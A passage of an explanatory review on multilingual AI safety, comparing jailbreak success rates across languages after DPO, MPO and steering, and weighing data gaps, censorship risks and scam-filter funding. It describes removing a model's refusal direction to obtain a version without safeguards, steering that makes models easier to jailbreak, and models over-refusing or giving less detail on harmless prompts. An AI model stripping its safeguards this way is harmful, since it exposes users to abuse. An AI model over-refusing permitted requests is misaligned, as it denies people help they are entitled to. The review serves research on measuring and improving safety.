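| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama, ordinary DPO | Llama, MPO | Gemma 2 9B, before | Gemma, MPO |
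|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 6.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Chinese | 20.3% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| Arabic | 16.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% | 20.3% | 16.5% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% | 14.6% | 7.9% |

Ordinary DPO hardly helped Llama in Swahili, while MPO cut the rate by more than two-thirds using the same preference pairs. Some of that improvement may come from clear refusals replacing nonsense, which improves the score more than it protects potential victims.

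Llama's average general-knowledge score in the six other languages fell from 45.4 to 44.7, and its mathematics score rose from 40.1 to 44.7. But neither test contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model that had become too quick to refuse them could still score well on both.

The method also needs a language in which the model is already safe. When Zhao and colleagues used Llama's gap in Bengali as the target, the average attack success rate was 58.2%, compared with 31.9% when they used its gap in English. They defend using English by arguing that safety guidelines are universal. That is reasonable for bomb-making, but the method can't transfer a judgement about a local harm if the model never learned that judgement in English.

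*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a model's internal activity. The method adds a term to the training objective that encourages the model to represent the same content in the same direction in every language. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, it doesn't require sample answers in the other languages, which could make it useful where few exist.

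### The cost of safety training in larger models

Safety training can make a chatbot less useful in some languages than in others. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this in four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. They gave harmless prompts that sounded dangerous to each model and to a version of it with the refusal direction removed. The safety cost is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 mini rated the version without safeguards more helpful. In a hypothetical example, if that version wins 40% of the time in English and 50% in Korean, the safety cost is 10 percentage points higher in Korean.

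The tests covered English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. In Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B, safety training had a larger downside in the other languages than in English, though it improved safety by similar amounts. Llama 3.3 70B showed smaller differences between languages. In Qwen3 32B, the downside was small in some languages, but only because the model's safeguards rarely took effect there.

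Even when both versions answered, the one with safeguards often gave less practical detail. Counting refusals would therefore measure only part of the loss in usefulness.

Removing the refusal direction only approximates a model that never had safety training, and none of these languages is low-resource in MultiJail's grouping. Still, given this finding, developers who extend safety training to isiZulu should check whether the model still answers harmless requests in isiZulu and whether those answers are as helpful as before.

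### Steering a model while it runs

Steering requires much less data than retraining. Aziz and colleagues needed only 64 labelled examples per language to raise refusals of harmful prompts in low-resource languages by 23 points. Refusals of harmless prompts also rose slightly.

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* describes a method that takes the refusal direction from English prompts and applies it in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, without needing labelled examples in those languages. The method may not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since Oppong and colleagues found only a weak link between harmful prompts in low-resource languages and the English direction. If they are right, a developer would need another way to decide when to steer, such as the small classifier that Aziz and colleagues used.

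A developer can also edit the parts of a model that contribute most to harmful answers. In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues adjust only the attention heads (the parts of a model that pass information between tokens) most responsible for such answers in each language. They report far fewer policy violations without a loss of overall performance, including in low-resource settings. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a related method by Liang and colleagues, which reduced attack success in low-resource languages and hardly affected reasoning.

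Steering can have side effects that ordinary tests miss. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) examined steering methods that make models refuse fewer harmless requests. The models kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests, but they became much easier to jailbreak. A developer who uses steering to correct over-refusal in Hausa should therefore also test jailbreaks in Hausa.

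Most of the improvements in this section have appeared only in small open models. Üstün and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter model, while MPO, MSafeTemp and the experiment by Aziz and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. But the work on European languages also included a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Larger models might need less help or respond differently, and companies may already use similar methods without publishing the results.

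### The data that is missing

Both MPO and MSafeTemp start with English prompts, so they can spread English safety judgements to other languages but add few new ones. Preference judgements by native speakers, data on locally defined harms and labelled examples of local scams are all in short supply.

Hausa speakers would supply preference judgements by comparing answers written in Hausa and choosing the safer or more helpful one. Volunteers can produce language data on a large scale. Over a year, 2,997 people from 110 countries contributed about 204,000 prompts with answers in 65 languages to the dataset behind Aya. But these are examples of how to follow instructions and don't include judgements about which of two answers is safer.

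Speakers may not always need to compare pairs of examples. Lemofouet and colleagues report that, for Singlish, Lim and colleagues reduced toxicity by 99% using ordinary fine-tuning combined with a method that learns from separate good and bad examples.

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) distinguishes global harms from local ones in human-written prompts. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous anywhere, for example, while a caste slur may mean nothing to someone outside South Asia. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, prompts with local terms succeeded about as often as prompts with generic ones, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours were triggered by both, so local terms reveal different failures.

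Local scams are easier to define but harder to collect, because phone networks, banks and police receive the reports, while researchers usually have to ask the public for examples. Earlier sections described small collections in Nigerian Pidgin and Chichewa, and one from Mozambique that contains only Portuguese.

Larger language programmes have other priorities. Whitehead (2026), in *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*, reports that the projects cover languages, dialects and sign languages used by over 500 million people. The article links them to health, farming and justice, but not to AI safety or fraud. Their data could still help indirectly, for example by training a filter to recognise genuine messages from clinics.

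### Misuse, censorship and control of the data

Training text that helps a model write better Hausa also helps scammers who use it. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers models towards Hindi or Spanish, warns that fluent local text can make misleading content more accessible. The Aya model showed a similar effect before its safety training. It gave harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4, to about 82% of the test requests in English but 65% in isiZulu, probably because it wrote isiZulu less well.

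Lucas and colleagues reply that developers can keep safety data separate from the data that builds general ability. This answers the objection for small safety datasets, since a few hundred refusals won't teach a model much Hausa, but not for programmes that aim to make models fluent. The better defence of those programmes is that withholding text would deny millions of people a useful chatbot, while scammers could still hire people who speak the language. The programmes could also reduce the danger by collecting scam messages and improving filters before the models become fluent.

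A classifier that works better in a minority language could also help a government censor the people who speak it. Lucas and colleagues, citing Freedom House, say that at least 22 countries require platforms to use automated moderation to remove disfavoured speech.

The source of the rules therefore matters. Zhao and colleagues (not the team behind MPO) took the definitions of harm in their BabelSafe benchmark from 17 regional regulatory sources. This makes a classifier more relevant to local law, but if the law bans peaceful criticism, a more accurate classifier enforces the ban more effectively. Lucas and colleagues recommend independent audits, public reporting and standards for governments that buy these systems. They also want communities to help define harm and developers to publish how often their systems block legitimate requests. These measures would help most where courts and journalists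 can act on the results, so they would do the least under the governments that cause the most concern.

A scam filter on someone's own phone carries less risk than a platform's moderation. The filter can move a message to a spam folder, where the owner can still read it, while a platform can remove a post for everyone. But a government could retrain the filter on political messages, so the owner should be able to see what it has hidden and switch it off.

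Communities may also do the work without controlling how it is used. Lucas and colleagues say communities should be able to refuse, share in the benefits, and allow research while forbidding commercial use. They point to Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of their language data.

These conditions conflict with the way many researchers share data. Üstün and colleagues released their model under a licence that allows commercial use, and the MSafeTemp team released its dataset under a permissive one. Open release lets small local groups use the data for free, but large companies can use it too, and nobody can easily take it back. A community could instead keep the data and approve each use, but this would slow research, and someone would have to pay to run the system.

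### Safety examples or scam messages

Suppose a funder wants to protect isiZulu speakers from scams and can pay for only one dataset. It could fund either a set of harmful requests with safe answers for training chatbots, or a shared collection of scam messages for training filters that screen incoming messages.

The invented example in the section on whether the weaknesses add up allows a rough comparison. Training on safety examples that made refusals as good as in English would cut the number of victims per 1,000 attempts from 28.5 to 27.0. Training filters on scam messages until they worked as well as in English would cut it to 7.1. If that training closed only half of the filters' gap with English, so that 12.5% of scams got through instead of 20%, there would be about 18 victims. Filters would only have to let through 19% of scams instead of 20% to match the benefit of better refusals.

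Besides the text of each scam message, the collection should include its date, the type of scam and any link or sender details that contributors can safely share. It should also include genuine messages from banks, churches and relatives, because a filter trained only on scams may block too many genuine messages. Speakers could label the messages, and phone networks and banks could supply new ones as scammers change their methods.

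The collection would protect people only if the companies that run filters used it, so the funder should get their agreement first. It would help most with messages that have no known bad link, though it might do little against the friendly opening messages of a romance scam.

Buying the safety examples would do more for people who use chatbots themselves. When the mother in Mombasa asks a chatbot about a market product, no scam filter screens her question, so her protection depends on how well the chatbot answers in Kiswahili.
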